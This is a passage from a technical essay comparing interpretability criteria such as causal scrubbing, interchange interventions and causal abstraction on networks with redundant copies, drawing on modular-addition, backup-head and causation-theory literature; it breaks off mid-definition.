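Causal scrubbing catches the misdescription but not the omission. Suppose the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, all equally likely, so that the network outputs yes one third of the time. Since 7 and 18 are both at least 5, the explanation with the misdescription allows one to be swapped for the other in the nodes it describes as checking only that. But those nodes compute the full range check, so they output no on 18. On input 7, four of the five votes become equally likely to be yes or no, and the overall rate of yes answers falls from 16/48 to 11/48. The three-of-five explanation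 allows no such harmful swap, so it gets a perfect score.

The comparison describes causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as attempts to accept only explanations that contain every mechanism relevant to the behaviour, so that an explanation of a network with two copies must include both. This is true when the network averages the copies' outputs. When the copies vote, it is true for interchange interventions that change several nodes at once, but not for causal scrubbing, which forbids the swap that would reveal the omitted copy.

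Causal scrubbing is stricter than the other tests in that it splits nodes that feed several later nodes, which lets it mix values from more inputs than the original graph allows. That makes no difference here, because each copy feeds only the vote.

### Checking every value after every change

Interchange interventions compare only outputs. Causal abstraction also compares the values in between, and for that it needs a translation, written $\tau$, from the network's values to the explanation's. The explanation is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that has a translation,

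$$\tau\big(F_{L,i}(x)\big) = F_{H,\tau(i)}(x).$$

$F_{L,i}(x)$ lists all the values in the network after the intervention, and $F_{H,\tau(i)}(x)$ lists all the values in the explanation after the translated intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then making it in the explanation. In the comparison's version, the translation must also leave the output unchanged. Otherwise a researcher could translate every output to the same constant, leaving the explanation with nothing to explain.

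Checking intermediate values rules out explanations that include mechanisms the network doesn't have. Suppose the five-copy network also contains an unused node that is always 0, and someone describes it as a sixth copy that has no effect on the vote. No swap would reveal the mistake in the output, but causal abstraction would, because no translation can turn a constant 0 into a copy's answer, which is yes on some inputs and no on others.

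Any mismatch in the output also violates the condition, so an explanation fails if it names only one of two averaged copies or only three of five voting copies. The comparison concludes that full causal abstraction accepts an explanation only if it includes all the mechanisms important for the output and no invented ones, though it expresses doubt about what "important" should mean here.

Lorenz and Tull (2026) relate this standard to interchange interventions in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. Causal abstraction covers any values a researcher might write into the relevant nodes. A weaker version, which they call interchange abstraction, covers only values the network produces on some input. The two versions agree for a single yes/no copy, since the copy outputs both 0 and 1 on ordinary inputs. They can differ when a researcher treats several copies as one unit, because ordinary inputs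 never make the copies disagree.

### Dropping a copy but keeping its influence

Marginalization, as Geiger and colleagues call it, is a legitimate way to drop a variable from a causal explanation. It removes the variable and links its parents directly to its children, so that its influence remains.

Their example is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first hidden node computes $x_1 - x_2$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The second does the same for $x_2 - x_1$, and the third computes $x_1 + x_2$. The output is half their sum. Removing the third node links the output directly to $x_1$ and $x_2$, which it then adds itself.

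The same operation on the average of two copies gives an explanation whose output is

$$\frac{h_1 + g(x)}{2},$$

where $h_1$ stands for the named copy $g_1$. The omitted copy is no longer a variable, but the explanation still includes its contribution through a direct link from the input. If a researcher overwrites $g_1$, both outputs move by the same amount. For the vote, the corresponding explanation counts the three named copies and adds two votes for $g(x)$. It gives the right prediction when two named copies change, because it still has three votes for the original answer.

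These explanations could not be written in Redwood Research's format because the network has no edge directly from the input to the last node. They pass under Geiger and colleagues' definition because it does not test interventions on variables that the explanation drops.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), which introduced the strict form called constructive abstraction, uses a rule that covers interventions on omitted copies. The rule translates each intervention on the network according to which states of the explanation remain possible. If all of them do, the intervention translates to no intervention, and the explanation's values must stay the same. Overwriting an omitted copy leaves all of them possible. In the two-copy average, it changes the network's output by up to one half while the explanation predicts no change, so even the version with the direct link fails.

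The two definitions also give different results for the network in the comments on causal scrubbing that computes $\sin(x) + \sin(x) - \sin(x)$. An explanation that includes only one of the positive components passes Geiger and colleagues' test, because the two omitted components still cancel. Under Beckers and Halpern's rule, a researcher may overwrite just one of the omitted components, so that they no longer cancel, which reveals both.

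Anyone who wants an explanation to account for every copy should therefore check that the definition allows changes to the parts the explanation leaves out. The choice of definition matters less for an explanation without the direct link, because overwriting the named copies is enough to reveal what it omits from both the average and the vote.

### Checking one step at a time

A locally consistent abstraction has to satisfy a condition at each node of the explanation separately. Let $X$ be a node in the explanation, $\Pi X$ the network node it stands for, and $\mathbf{v}$ the values of that network node's parents. The condition is

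$$f_X\big(\tau(\mathbf{v})\big) = \tau\big(f_{\Pi X}(\mathbf{v})\big),$$

where $f_X$ and $f_{\Pi X}$ are the functions that compute the two nodes from their parents. The translation on the left discards any parent that the explanation omits. In words, taking one step in the network and then translating the result must give the same value as translating first and then taking one step in the explanation.

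For the two-copy average, the explanation has two steps. In the first step, $g_1$ computes $g(x)$, as the explanation says. In the second step, the explanation outputs $g_1$, but the network outputs $(g_1 + g_2)/2$. These outputs are equal only if $g_1 = g_2$, which depends on where the two values come from. The comparison lists several possibilities.

If both values come from one input, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are equal, and so are the two outputs. The explanation therefore passes without error, and would do so even if it included only one copy out of a hundred. The copies never disagree in this version of the test, so the test cannot distinguish an average of copies from a single copy.

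If each parent gets its own input, the copies disagree half the time. When they disagree, the network outputs 0.5 while the explanation outputs 0 or 1, so the explanation fails, with an average squared error of 0.125.

The same happens when an explanation names three of five voting copies. If all five get the same input, they agree and the explanation passes. If each gets a separate input, the majority of the named three differs from the majority of all five when the named copies split two to one and both omitted copies match the minority. This happens on 3/4 × 1/4, or 18.75 percent, of trials. If the named copies get separate inputs but the two omitted copies share one, the omitted copies always vote together and the disagreement rate doubles to 37.5 percent.

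The comparison's remark that the local test will often accept one of two averaged copies is therefore true of the version that uses a single input. When a researcher samples the parents separately, the local test detects the omission, as the output-based tests do, and in the voting network it detects an omission that causal scrubbing misses.

In practice, researchers would learn the translation rather than specify it, and would count the explanation as correct if any translation made it work. This can hide part of an error. In the two-copy average with separate inputs, reading a 1 in $g_1$ as 0.875 and a 0 as 0.125 spreads the error over both steps and lowers the total from 0.125 to about 0.094. It can't bring the total to zero. Learning a translation can also be very hard. A network node might hold a scrambled version of the input that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.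 If the matching node in the explanation holds the input itself, finding the translation means reversing the scrambling.

The local test treats small errors differently from the other tests. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, with 64-bit numbers, and the explanation describes the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the local error is small. Over a long simulation, however, the rounding differences grow until the two outputs are unrelated, and the explanation fails completely under causal scrubbing or interchange intervention accuracy. A researcher who mainly wants to know whether each step is described correctly may prefer the local test.

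If the local condition held exactly for all possible values of the parents, the explanation would also be a causal abstraction. Lorenz and Tull use essentially the same equation to define a stronger kind of causal abstraction, called mechanism-level abstraction. It requires each mechanism in the explanation to match a particular arrangement of mechanisms in the network, in addition to the usual agreement after interventions. The local condition therefore allows omitted copies because it is checked only for a restricted set of parent values, not because it is checked one step at a time.

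### Merging the copies into one variable

An explanation can also account for all five copies without giving each its own variable, by putting them in one cluster as described earlier. Geiger and colleagues show that any match between a network and a simpler explanation can be broken down into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. Here the researcher merges the five copies into one variable with 32 possible settings, then reduces those settings to yes and no. The 30 settings in which the copies disagree have no translation.

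The resulting explanation is the chain from the input to $g$ to the output. It passes because Geiger and colleagues count only interventions that set a whole cluster and translate into interventions on the explanation. An interchange intervention on the cluster takes all five values from the same source input, so the copies agree. The average, the vote and the explanation then all give the answer for that source input, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100 percent.

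The restriction excludes every intervention that makes the copies disagree. Overwriting $g_1$ alone doesn't set the whole cluster, and overwriting the cluster with 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 produces a setting with no translation. These interventions show how many copies there are and how the network combines them. Without them, the merged explanation would pass for any number of copies, like the single box labelled "computes $g$" in causal scrubbing. It would also pass whether the network combined the copies with an average, a majority vote, an OR or an AND.

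Beckers and Halpern discuss a similar case with human voters. Their detailed model has 99 people who vote for or against a proposal, and two advertisements that may influence them. The simpler model replaces the voters with three groups of 33 and records only each group's votes in favour and the overall result. They stress that the example works only if the model doesn't allow interventions on individual voters. It isn't clear what making the third voter say yes would mean in a model that contains only group totals. Lorenz and Tull use the same example and confirm that the simpler model is a constructive abstraction, with interventions that set whole groups.

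Each group's result has to be recorded as a total number of yes votes, not just as a yes or no. If 17 people in each of two groups voted yes and everyone else voted no, two of the three groups would have a majority in favour, but the proposal would have only 34 of 99 votes. Merging is safe only if it preserves whatever later steps depend on. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing variables with their sum when two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. This would happen in a network that gave its copies unequal weights, because the number of yes answers would no longer determine the output.

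### Merged copies that disagree

Geiger and colleagues allow some settings to have no translation, but Beckers and Halpern require one for every setting, including those in which the copies disagree. Under that requirement, the two combining rules need different merged variables.

For the vote, a yes/no variable is still enough if the translation takes the majority of the five copies. The setting 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 translates to yes, and the network outputs yes. Under this translation, Beckers and Halpern's rule even covers interventions on individual copies:

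- Overwriting one or two copies with 0 leaves both majorities possible, because the remaining copies could still vote either way. The rule translates this to no intervention, and on an ordinary input the network's answer indeed stays the same.
- Overwriting three or more copies with 0 forces the majority to be no. The rule translates this to setting the merged variable to no, and the network also outputs no.

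Overwriting copies with 1 works the same way, as do mixtures of the two. The merged explanation of the vote therefore passes even when the copies disagree, though it still omits the number of copies. The same reasoning applies to an OR or an AND if the translation is adjusted.

A yes/no variable fails for the average, because the setting 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 makes the network output 0.8, and an explanation that uses only a yes or no can't produce that number. The merged variable needs at least six values, such as the number of copies equal to 1, from zero to five. With that count, the explanation passes. Overwriting one copy with 0 rules out a count of five but leaves the other five counts possible. No intervention on the merged variable matches this, so the rule excludes overwriting a single copy.

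Under a complete translation, an explanation of an average must therefore include a count, which gives the number of copies. An explanation of a vote can omit the count, because the vote depends only on which side has the majority.

Beckers and Halpern's rule excludes single-copy interventions on the average only because the copies have two values. They also give an example with averages of real numbers, where their definition covers more interventions than they state. They say it covers only those that set a whole group or leave it alone, but fixing one real number in a group still leaves every average possible, provided the others can take any value. The rule would therefore translate this intervention to no intervention, although the average changes. The merged explanation would then fail unless the researcher listed the allowed interventions. Activations in trained networks are usually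 real numbers, so anyone who merges averaged components needs to state that list.

### Results for four explanations

The table applies the tests to exact copies, with causal scrubbing measured by loss. The explanation with a node for each copy is assumed to state the correct combining rule.

| Explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Causal abstraction | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
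| One of two averaged copies | Fails, with 75% of loss recovered | Fails | Fails | Passes if all activations come from one input; fails if each parent gets its own |
| Three of five voting copies | Passes | Passes if one copy changes at a time; fails if several change together | Fails | Passes if all activations come from one input; fails if each parent gets its own |
| All copies, each as its own node | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
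| All copies merged into one variable | Passes | Passes | Passes, but for an average only if mixed settings have no translation or the variable keeps a count | Passes |

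## Near-identical copies in trained networks

The copies discussed so far have mostly been exact, which makes the criteria easy to compare, but training rarely produces parts that match so closely. When parts make different errors, those errors can offset one another, so an explanation that leaves out some of the parts may describe the network's method correctly but be wrong about how well the network performs.

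### What a vote gains from imperfect copies

Suppose each copy in a voting network answers $g$ correctly on 80 percent of inputs, and the copies make their mistakes independently. A vote of three is right when at least two of them are:

$$0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.896.$$

By the same calculation, a vote of five copies is right on 94.2 percent of inputs, and a vote of seven on 96.7 percent. Voting helps because each copy is right more than half the time. If each were right only 40 percent of the time, a vote of three would be right on 35 percent of inputs.

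The table compares four explanations of the five-copy vote, each run as its own program.

| Explanation | How often it is right | How often it matches the network |
|---|---|---|
| The answer of one copy | 80% | 81.4% |
| The majority of three copies | 89.6% | 92.3% |
| The majority of all five | 94.2% | 100% |
| The correct answer to $g$ | 100% | 94.2% |

If the copies were exact, every entry would be 100 percent. In this network, an explanation that includes only one copy describes the method but not the accuracy, because the vote removes 71 percent of the errors that one copy makes. Predicting the network's output with $g$ alone is right more often than predicting it with any one of three of the copies, but it is wrong on every input where the network makes a mistake.

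Shared mistakes reduce the gain from voting. If the copies are either all right or all wrong on a randomly chosen fraction $r$ of inputs, and err independently on the rest, the correlation between any two copies' errors is $r$. As $r$ increases, the vote's accuracy falls linearly towards that of a single copy.

| Correlation of errors | One copy | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
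| 0.25 | 80% | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The gain depends on more than the correlation between pairs. Suppose instead that every copy is right on the same half of the inputs, and that on the other half each copy is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. Each copy is still right on 80 percent of inputs, and the correlation is 0.25, but a vote of five is right on only 84.1 percent, not 90.7 percent.

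### Modular addition at several frequencies

The best-studied candidates for copies come from networks trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with $p = 113$, using 30 percent of the possible pairs. The network places each number on a circle, adds the two angles, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

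$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. The frequency $k$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. The network does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. A weighted sum of these five cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores.

In exact arithmetic one frequency would be enough, because each cosine equals 1 only at the correct answer. But the margin would be tiny, since the best wrong answer would score 0.9985. If all five frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59, because a wrong answer that scores high at some frequencies scores low at others. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five raised the loss substantially, while removing other frequencies did not.

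The combining rule is therefore a sum. The frequencies are versions of one method, and all rank the same answer highest. They are not strict copies, because they compute different cosines and a value from one cannot replace a value from another.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found versions that fail on different inputs. They trained similar networks with $p = 59$. Those without learned attention used another method, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. Its scores contain the extra factor

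$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{59}\right)\right|,$$

which is close to zero when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues describe such networks as running several imperfect copies of the method in parallel. One network relied mainly on three circles, with $k$ equal to 3, 17 and 44. When the two inputs differ by 10, the factors are 0.03, 0.93 and 0.13, so the circle with $k = 17$ does nearly all the work.

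With only one circle left in place, that network was right on 32.8 percent of inputs. With three, it was right on 91.4 percent according to the main text and 99.7 percent according to a footnote. An explanation that names only one circle therefore describes the right method, but that circle alone gives the wrong answer on about two thirds of the inputs.

A majority vote could not produce this gain from circles that weak. If three circles were each right 32.8 percent of the time with independent errors, at least two would be right on only 25 percent of inputs, and at least one on only 70 percent. The network does better partly because the circles tend to fail on different inputs. Adding their scores also helps, since a circle that slightly favors a wrong answer can still give the correct one a high score.

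McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained networks with one to four layers on modular addition over a wide range of moduli, and found that the number of frequencies the networks used grew with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding instead used every available frequency. Solutions with a single frequency exist, but their margins are poor and they rarely appear.

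A theorem in the same paper helps to explain the logarithm. It treats the frequencies as random choices and gives a number of frequencies that is enough for a chosen margin. For a modulus of 113, six frequencies give the correct answer a lead of more than 0.1 per frequency, with a probability of at least 90 percent. Eight are enough for a modulus ten times as large.

### Whether the sum is a majority vote

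In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the combining step as majority voting. They trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden neurons for $p = 23$. Each neuron ended up with one of 11 frequencies, and the neurons that shared a frequency had phases (starting angles) spread evenly around the circle.

A single neuron's score has a useful part, which peaks at the correct answer, and two noise terms that depend on the neuron's phase. When the neurons' phases are evenly spread, most of the noise cancels. In He and colleagues' idealised version of the network, this leaves a peak at the correct answer and two false peaks half as high, one at twice each input.

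This is a vote only in a loose sense. Each neuron adds a number to the score of every possible answer, and the network gives the answer with the highest total. A neuron with a larger activation therefore counts for more, which is not true of the yes/no votes in the five-copy network. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) writes the output of a similar network as an average over its hidden neurons. It proves that, if the phases are random, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

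He and colleagues also tested how much the variety among neurons matters. They built networks of 128 neurons each and limited the frequencies available.

| Frequencies used | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 0.00000003 |
| All 11 | 0.000000000000007 |

With all 11 frequencies kept but the phases confined to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 from guessing evenly among the 23 answers. The neurons are useful because they differ. A set of 128 exact duplicates of one neuron would multiply its noise along with its signal.

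Other training runs produce a similar spread. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that the 1,024 neurons of a network trained on a related task divided almost equally among the available frequencies.

### Neurons that share the work

The number of neurons that carry out a method depends on the training procedure as well as the task. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition with $p = 31$. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. They compared ordinary training with a version that rescaled the learning signal to be the same size for every neuron in the first hidden layer. Both versions produced the same circle-based method.

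To count the neurons in use, they measured the size $a_j$ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}.$$

The effective number of neurons equals the actual number if all the weights are the same size, and 1 if a single neuron has all the weight. Ordinary training gave about 154 effective neurons, and equal signals gave about 254. Test accuracy was slightly lower with equal signals, at 97.6 percent compared with 99.8 percent.

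A circuit search would find circuits of different sizes in these two networks. Sager and colleagues removed neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least harm, until accuracy fell below 90 percent. They could remove 191 neurons from the ordinary network and 160 from the other. In networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, and a stricter limit of 95 percent, the search kept 33 to 98 neurons after ordinary training and 138 to 229 after training with equal signals.

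Dropout also spread the computation across more neurons. This fits Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but it is only indirect evidence because these were neurons in a much smaller network.

The same networks show how choosing the highest score can hide the loss of a few terms in a sum. Removing the two strongest of the 15 input frequencies left the ordinary network 83 percent accurate. Removing four left it 44 percent accurate, so the second pair reduced accuracy more than twice as much as the first. Keeping only the two strongest gave 23 percent accuracy, so they were far from sufficient.

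In 2021, Doimo and colleagues described something closer to true copies in image-recognition networks with a wide last hidden layer. The neurons in that layer split into groups that carried the same information and differed only by independent noise, so each copy was a whole group rather than a single neuron. Above a critical width, wider layers had more such groups. The output layer adds up weighted activations, which is close to averaging the groups and so reduces the independent noise.

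### Self-repair in language models

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair, in which a network compensates for an ablated component. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) gives a measure of it from earlier work by Rushing and Nanda:

$$\Delta\text{logit} \approx -\text{DE} + \text{self-repair}.$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right answer's lead when a head is removed, and DE is the head's direct effect on that lead. If a head directly adds 1 to the lead and removing it lowers the lead by only 0.3, self-repair is 0.7. The paper found that one head's self-repair grew as the model was trained further on the name-completion task. The paper suggested that dropout may have increased the number of backups, but did not confirm this.

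*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that self-repair has a single explanation, which is that the compensating components are counterweights that oppose the main component all the time. The backups found in 2022 and 2023 had looked like components that switch on after damage. By the paper's account, Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair partly to normalisation, which rescales activations, and partly to neurons that normally oppose the removed head, and concluded that a single explanation was unlikely.

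Suppose a main component adds 1 to the right answer's lead, and a counterweight subtracts 0.7 of whatever the main component adds, leaving a lead of 0.3. Deleting the main component also removes the counterweight's subtraction, so the lead falls to 0. That is a drop of 0.3 rather than 1, so the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, even though no other component switched on or computed the answer.

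Ahmad and colleagues weakened the main signal in steps to distinguish a counterweight from a switch. A switch should stay at its resting value until the signal is weak enough and then respond, while a counterweight should respond in proportion throughout. They tested four language models on judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the total effect. Of 81 later components these neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, 52 as counterweights and 16 in the same direction as the main signal. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two strengths in between, with $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

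In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the name-completion task followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights. This challenges the earlier picture of backup heads that do little on an ordinary run. If this finding is right, the heads' outputs combine as a sum with negative terms, not as an OR, and the compensating parts are not copies.

The evidence is strongest for gradual change. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not rule out smooth curves other than a straight line. In the four larger models, they studied only one task and chose components whose output vocabulary related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ for other tasks or components.

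Other evidence suggests that removing attention heads can both strengthen backups and weaken opposition to the answer. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from the language model Pythia-410M one at a time. As more were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copying opposed the answer less, until their opposition had almost disappeared by the tenth removal. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads did not reproduce the backup response, so the loss of that direct input cannot explain it.

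Removing heads one at a time is a poor way to find backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked 141 heads in GPT-2 small by how much each one's removal mattered. In the intact model, the eight known backups outranked other heads in only 60 percent of pairwise comparisons, where chance would give 50 percent. With the three main name movers removed, the figure rose to 94 percent. This shows that the backups can substitute for the name movers, but not that they compute the same function.

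### Joint ablations in a cell model

Comparing joint and single ablations can also help identify the combining rule. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) did this with Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on records of gene activity in about 100 million cells. Kendiukhov used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into features that are easier to interpret, and ablated eight sets of three features in every combination. Each combination was tested on 200 cells, and the effects were measured on features in layer 17.

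For features A, B and C, the redundancy ratio is

$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|},$$

where each $d$ is the size of the effect after ablating the features in its subscript. The ratio was about 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples from the same biological pathway. Joint effects fell below the sum of the separate effects in 94 percent of the 5,000 cases measured, and exceeded it in only seven cases.

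Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy, with each feature carrying enough of its pathway's information for later steps. But interchangeable copies would usually give a different result. The next table shows the expected results for two parts when the output is 1 and ablation sets a part's contribution to 0.

| Arrangement | Effect of ablating A | Effect of ablating B | Effect of ablating both | Ratio |
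|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, averaged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies joined by an OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | No finite value |
| A main part and a backup that restores 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Two copies joined by an AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two steps in a chain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If one feature could stand in for another, ablating either alone would have little effect and the ratio would be above 1. Kendiukhov's method would count that as synergy, which the study almost never found. The ratios of 0.74 and 0.59 lie between the ratio for effects that add, which is 1, and the ratio for a chain, which is one half for pairs and one third for triples.

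A chain is a plausible explanation because each set of three contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so ablating the layer 0 feature may already remove much of what the later two depend on. The effect sizes are also standardised (each change is divided by its variability), so they may not add up even if the raw changes do.

The one set that mixed two biological pathways had a ratio of 0.56, slightly lower than the average for the others. This suggests that low ratios don't depend on the features sharing a pathway, though a single set is weak evidence. The study shows that the features' effects overlap, but not that the features are copies or that Geneformer combines them by a vote, by an OR, or by using one as a backup for another. Repeating the test on features from the same layer would rule out the most obvious kind of chain, in which a feature in one layer affects a feature in a later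 layer.

### Measurements that distinguish copies from substitutes

An experimenter who suspects that several parts are copies can start by recording each part's answer on the same inputs. Zhong and colleagues did this for whole circles by leaving one in place at a time. For two parts that answer a yes/no question correctly with probability $p$, the rate of agreement is

$$1 - 2p(1-p)(1-r),$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their errors. If both are right 80 percent of the time, they agree on 68 percent of inputs when their errors are independent and on 84 percent when the correlation is 0.5. Two parts that are each right 99 percent of the time agree on 98 percent of inputs even if their errors are unrelated. High agreement therefore says little about shared errors unless the experimenter also reports each part's accuracy.

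When parts are equally accurate, combining them improves accuracy less the more they agree. Parts that always agree are the clearest copies, and combining them doesn't improve accuracy at all. The correlation between pairs is not enough to predict the gain, so the experimenter should also measure the accuracy of the combined answer and compare it with the accuracy expected if the parts' errors were independent. Separate results for easy and hard inputs would show where the copies fail together.

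The next step is to ablate the parts one at a time, in small groups and all together. If ablated copies abstain and a coin toss settles any tie, accuracy in the five-copy vote with independent errors changes as follows.

| Working copies | Exact copies | Copies that are right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 100% | 89.6% |
| 2 | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
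| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Imperfect copies are easier to detect, because removing even one lowers accuracy by 4.6 points. Removing all five together lowers accuracy by about 1.9 times the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. An experimenter who stopped after two removals would see a small loss, then no further loss, and might wrongly conclude that the remaining copies didn't matter.

The Shapley value hides these differences because it averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. Five identical copies each get one fifth of the credit whether the network averages them, takes a vote, or joins them with an OR or an AND. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average with the smallest contribution in any order, so a part counts as redundant if it adds nothing in at least one order. On an input where the answer is yes, each copy gets one fifth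 if the network averages them and zero if it uses a vote or an OR.

It also gives zero for each copy in an AND, because a copy added before the others has no effect, even though the network needs all five. Zheng and Raskutti's method assumes that a part that adds nothing in one context will add nothing when more parts are present, which is false for an AND. Reporting the single and joint effects separately avoids the problem, because removing a single copy already distinguishes an AND from a vote or an OR.

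## Whether each copy is a cause of the output

Suppose the five copies vote on an input whose answer is yes. All five output 1, and any three would have been enough. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when fewer than all of the causes present would have produced it. An explanation that names three copies leaves out causes of the output only if the other two are causes, and theories of causation disagree about whether they are.

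Most of these theories concern actual causality, the causes of a particular event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts this with type causality, which covers general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer". The event here is the network's output on a single yes input. As before, the results for the five-copy network come from working through the definitions by hand.

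### The but-for test

Event C is a but-for cause of event E if both happened and E would not have happened without C. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, traces the idea to David Hume and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury lawsuits.

If the network averages its copies, overwriting one with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.8. Each copy is therefore a but-for cause of the output being exactly 1, but not of it being above 0.5, since 0.8 is also above 0.5. In the vote, no copy is a but-for cause of the yes, because four yes votes remain without it. Chockler and Halpern (2004) make the same point in *Responsibility and Blame* about an election won 11–0. Changing one vote would not change the result, so no vote counts as a cause under the but-for test.

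The philosopher David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory, counted C as a cause of E if a chain of events leads from C to E and each event depends on the one before. This rule doesn't make a voting copy a cause of the output. Suppose the network counts the votes and then decides. Without $g_1$ the count would have been 4, so the count's being exactly 5 depends on $g_1$. But the output doesn't depend on the count's being exactly 5, because a count of 4 would also give a yes.

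Lewis did not think this refuted his theory. In a 1986 postscript to his paper "Causation", he argued that a theory of causation must agree with common sense only where common sense is firm. He thought it wasn't firm when an effect has several sufficient causes and nothing favors one over another, so either verdict was acceptable from a theory that succeeded elsewhere. He later proposed that a cause may influence how or when an effect happens, as well as whether it does. Under that proposal, the averaged copies count as causes, but a single voting copy does not, because it doesn't influence the output in any of these ways.

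### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, reject the but-for test as inadequate and argue for a weaker kind of necessity, in which a cause only has to be a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the effect. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, gave a well-known earlier version of this idea. He proposed that what people call a cause is often an INUS condition: an *i*nsufficient but *n*ecessary part of a condition that is *u*nnecessary but *s*ufficient for the effect.

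Each voting copy meets this description. For example, $g_1$ is part of the trio $g_1, g_2, g_3$. It is insufficient alone because one vote is not a majority, and it is necessary to the trio because the other two votes are not a majority either. The trio is sufficient but unnecessary, because $g_3, g_4, g_5$ would also form a majority. The same reasoning applies to every copy, since each belongs to six of the ten possible trios.

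For a condition to have caused an effect on a particular occasion, Mackie also required that no other sufficient condition lacking it was present. On a yes input, $g_2, g_3, g_4$ are all present and sufficient without $g_1$, so $g_1$ fails this requirement, as does every other copy. The copies are INUS conditions of the yes, but Mackie's full analysis does not count any of them as having caused it.

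Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, dropped that last requirement. His test, known as NESS, counts C as a cause of E if some set $S$ of conditions that actually occurred satisfies both

$$S \text{ is sufficient for } E \quad\text{and}\quad S \setminus \{C\} \text{ is not}.$$

Every voting copy passes with the same trios as before, but $S$ has to be small enough. If $S$ contains all five copies, removing one leaves four, which are still sufficient, so none of them looks necessary.

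The 2008 paper objects that the test does not define "sufficient", and illustrates the problem with one of Wright's cases. Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for death, so the test would count the poisoning as a cause. Halpern therefore requires a set of conditions to stay sufficient when any other facts from that occasion are held fixed, including the fact that the poison never took effect.

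In this version, a set must also guarantee the effect in every background situation, which for a network means on every input. If a researcher considered only yes inputs, the network would answer yes whatever the set contained, so no copy would be necessary. On a no input, forcing $g_2$ and $g_3$ to 1 leaves the answer at no, while forcing $g_1$ to 1 as well changes it to yes. A researcher can therefore apply this test by intervening on the network, as with the but-for test.

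### Causes that depend on a contingency

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) keeps the but-for test but allows other variables to be changed before the test is applied. Its definition applies to a set of variables $X$ with actual values $x$, in a model whose equations give each variable's value from the others. Under this definition, $X = x$ is a cause of $E$ if three conditions hold.

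1. $X = x$ and $E$ both actually happened.
2. The model's variables divide into two groups, $Z$ (which includes $X$) and $W$, and there are alternative values $x'$ and $w'$ such that:
   - setting $X$ to $x'$ and $W$ to $w'$ prevents $E$;
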